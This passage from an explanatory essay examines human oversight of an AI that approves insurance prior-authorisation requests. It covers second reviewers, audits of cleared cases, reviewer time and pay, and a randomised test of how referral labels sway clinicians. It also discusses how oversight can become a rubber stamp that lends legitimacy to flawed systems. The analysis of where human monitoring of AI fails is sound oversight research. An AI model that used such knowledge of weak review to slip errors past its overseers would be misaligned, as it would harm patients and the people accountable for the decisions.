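Suppose a request is refused only if two clinicians, working separately, both decide to refuse it. In the earlier calculation, one clinician, using the referral correctly, refused 167 valid requests and approved 255 failing ones. If two such clinicians made independent mistakes, they would refuse about 14 valid requests and approve 440 failing ones. At $5,000 for each wrong refusal and $1,000 for each wrong approval, the harm would fall from about $1.09 million to $510,000.

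Much of that improvement comes from making refusals harder rather than from adding a second reader. A single clinician who demanded enough evidence before refusing would reduce the harm to about $680,000 without any extra reviews. Two clinicians who read the same vague note will tend to make the same mistake, so the second reader would help less than these figures imply.

The insurer could save money by sending the second clinician only the 842 requests the first one wants to refuse. But then receiving a request would again suggest that it should be refused, so the insurer would have to mix in some that the first clinician approved. The second clinician also shouldn't see the first one's decision, or each may rely on the other, as Skitka's crews possibly did.

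### Auditing cleared cases

A second reader can't catch the AI's wrong approvals, because nobody reads the cases it approves. Because of the selective labels problem, the insurer has to check a random sample of these approvals, and the unmarked copies described earlier can serve as that sample. Auditors who know that the AI cleared a case may read it less carefully, like the radiologists who saw a scan without marks.

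The audit sample has to be large enough to reveal a change in the error rate. About 1% of the AI's approvals are wrong at the middle threshold, and this rose to 2.2% in the earlier example of drift. An audit of 1,000 approvals would find about 10 wrong ones before the drift and 22 after it. An audit of 200 would find about 2 and 4, a difference that could easily be chance.

The EDPS paper recommends checking a larger share of cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The insurer could concentrate on the 2,000 requests that the middle threshold approves but the tighter one would not, since they contain 50 of the 70 wrong approvals. It should still sample the others, because a new fault may affect requests that the software scores as safe.

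An audit comes after the decision, so it may catch an error too late to prevent harm. The hospital can still call a patient back if the audit finds a missed cancer within a week, but by the time it finds an unnecessary operation a month after approval, the surgeon may already have performed it.

### Time and pay

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology professionals gave more weight to the AI's estimate when they had only ten seconds. Limiting caseload can give reviewers time to form their own view, but the limit should be set in minutes of review time rather than number of files, because the requests left after automation take longer. At ten minutes each, 3,000 referrals take 500 hours. The limit also works only if the insurer hires enough clinicians to avoid a backlog.

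Performance targets can stop reviewers from checking decisions properly, even when they have full legal power to intervene. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent debt notices to people on benefits, and staff were supposed to review the notices. The EDPS paper reports that many staff processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices processed over accuracy.

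Neither the reviewers nor their employer should earn more when they refuse a request, which is how WISeR's companies are paid. That removes one incentive, but a clinician on a fixed salary still knows that refusals save the insurer money. The EDPS paper describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

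Fixed pay also gives reviewers no financial reason to be accurate, but this may not matter much, since a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect on the workers Beck and colleagues studied. At Croydon's visa office, managers mainly checked decisions that departed from the software, which gave reviewers a reason to agree with it. Reviewers have less reason to do so if managers check a random sample of all decisions.

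### A test for influence

Researchers have tested few of these remedies in approve-only systems, so an insurer that adopts one should measure whether it works. It can randomly show or hide the referral label on referred requests and compare the refusal rates. The queue has to include requests that the software did not refer, or the clinicians will know that the unlabelled ones were referred too.

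Suppose there are 200 requests in each group. Clinicians refuse 80 of those with the label (40%) and 56 of those without it (28%), a difference of 12 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 12, from about 3 to 21 points. The label probably increased refusals, but the insurer can't tell whether the effect was slight or very large. It would need about 1,900 requests in each group to reduce the margin to 3 points either way. An interval that included zero would not show that the label had no effect, because a test this small would usually fail to detect a true difference of 5 points.

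### Why the test needs known answers

The 12-point difference doesn't show whether the extra refusals were right. Suppose a panel of clinicians who never saw the label later reads all the files and finds that 62 of the 200 requests in each group fail the insurer's rules. The label could have produced the difference in at least two ways.

| | No label | Label makes clinicians read more carefully | Label only makes clinicians stricter |
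|---|---|---|---|
| Failing requests refused | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Valid requests refused | 16 | 25 | 31 |
| All refusals | 56 | 80 | 80 |
| Total mistakes | 38 | 32 | 44 |

The refusal rate is 40% in both labelled cases, but mistakes fall in one and rise in the other. They fall when the reviewer reads more carefully, because the label then prevents 15 wrong approvals and causes 9 wrong refusals. That is an improvement if all mistakes are equally bad, but if a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong approval, the label does more harm than good.

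The insurer can get some known answers more cheaply by taking copies of requests the AI has already approved and putting the label on a random half of them. About 99% of these requests are valid, so nearly every additional refusal in the labelled half is a mistake, and no patient is affected because the requests are copies. The insurer should tell its clinicians beforehand that some labels will be false, although the warning may make them less willing to rely on the label.

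A panel can be wrong too. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which a newer AI model disagreed with the official answer, and found that 12 of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous.

Organisations often report how frequently people override the software, but that rate can't replace this test. Officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that the officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The EDPS paper cites an audit in which Spanish police followed a similar tool for domestic violence in 95% of cases. Such figures are a reason to investigate, but careful reviewers also agree often with software that is usually right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first decision matches the AI's advice,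 nobody can tell whether they relied on the advice.

A high override rate is no better as evidence. In the insurance example, a clinician who made no mistakes would approve 69% of the referred requests. A clinician who chose 69% of them at random to approve would have the same override rate but would wrongly refuse about 640 of the 2,070 valid requests.

### When independence costs accuracy

The main objection to keeping reviewers independent is that they may be less accurate than the AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o alone would have classified 73.3% of statements correctly, compared with 72.3% for people who saw its estimates. People did worse than the AI on the statements it was confident about, mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. Their judgement did help on the statements it was unsure about, so dividing the work between people and the AI gave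 the best result, 74.9%.

One-directional authority provides only part of that gain. If the AI could only accept statements as true, people would judge all the statements it was confident were false, and would wrongly accept some of them.

The gain from dividing the work is also shrinking as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would judge 86.4% of statements correctly on its own with web access. Accuracy would rise to 86.7% if people decided the 14% of statements best left to them, but fall to 83.0% if people decided every statement after seeing the model's estimates. These are predictions based on how people responded to GPT-4o, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers.

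People can also make an AI's output worse by adjusting it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict American pupils' ranks in a maths test from short profiles. Each participant received estimates from either a statistical model or another person, and the two sources were chosen to be almost equally accurate. Participants who had to accept the estimates were wrong by an average of 17.4 percentile points, compared with 18.0 for those who could adjust them. Those who could adjust the estimates changed 64% of the better ones but only 60% of the worst quarter, and made smaller changes to the worst ones.

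A difference of 0.6 points is small, and these participants had little chance of finding the worst errors because they saw the same profile as the model and got no feedback. An insurer's clinician, however, can call the patient's doctor and learn something that isn't in the file.

Doctors don't always use good advice well either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

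Showing reviewers the AI's advice sometimes works better than hiding it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI that helps people check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't respond. People working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement. With the AI's help, they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following wrong advice. Hiding the AI's answer would have made their decisions more independent but less accurate.

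An insurer can test whether clinicians' independent judgement catches the AI's mistakes by comparing their provisional decisions, the AI's answers and the final decisions on requests with known answers. If clinicians catch many of the mistakes in their provisional decisions, independence is worth paying for. If they catch few, the insurer may do better to show them the AI's findings from the start, or to improve the AI and give clinicians information that the AI lacks.

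### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often can't do what oversight rules expect of them, so the rules can make flawed systems seem legitimate. An insurer accused of using biased software could reply that a clinician makes every refusal, and a regulator might then stop asking why the software refers so many valid requests from one group to clinicians.

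Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public can review the plan. The EDPS paper similarly calls for public evaluation and approval before deployment, and for a ban on systems that violate fundamental rights.

Human oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A clinician who signs a hundred refusals a day may have to answer for a wrong one, although someone else chose the threshold and the staffing. The EDPS paper recommends investigating causes like these before asking why the person didn't intervene.

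Defenders of human review reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. When a named clinician refuses a request, the patient can demand reasons from someone a court or medical board can question. Patients also need a person to hear their appeal, and most of the Medicare Advantage appeals described earlier succeeded. People can handle cases the rules didn't foresee, such as a patient who hasn't tried physiotherapy because of a broken leg.

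Many people want humans to monitor algorithms that make important decisions. When Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a human should do this, the average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The participants may not have known that their own adjustments had made the predictions worse, or they may have thought human oversight was worth some loss of accuracy.

These replies justify having a person who can reverse a decision, but not every form of routine review. Many patients never contest a refusal, so appeals can't replace careful review of the original request. It is also unfair to hold a clinician accountable for a refusal unless the insurer gave them enough time to read the file and the freedom to approve the request. A record of what the software showed the clinician, and what they had decided before seeing it, would help a court or medical board work out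 who was responsible.
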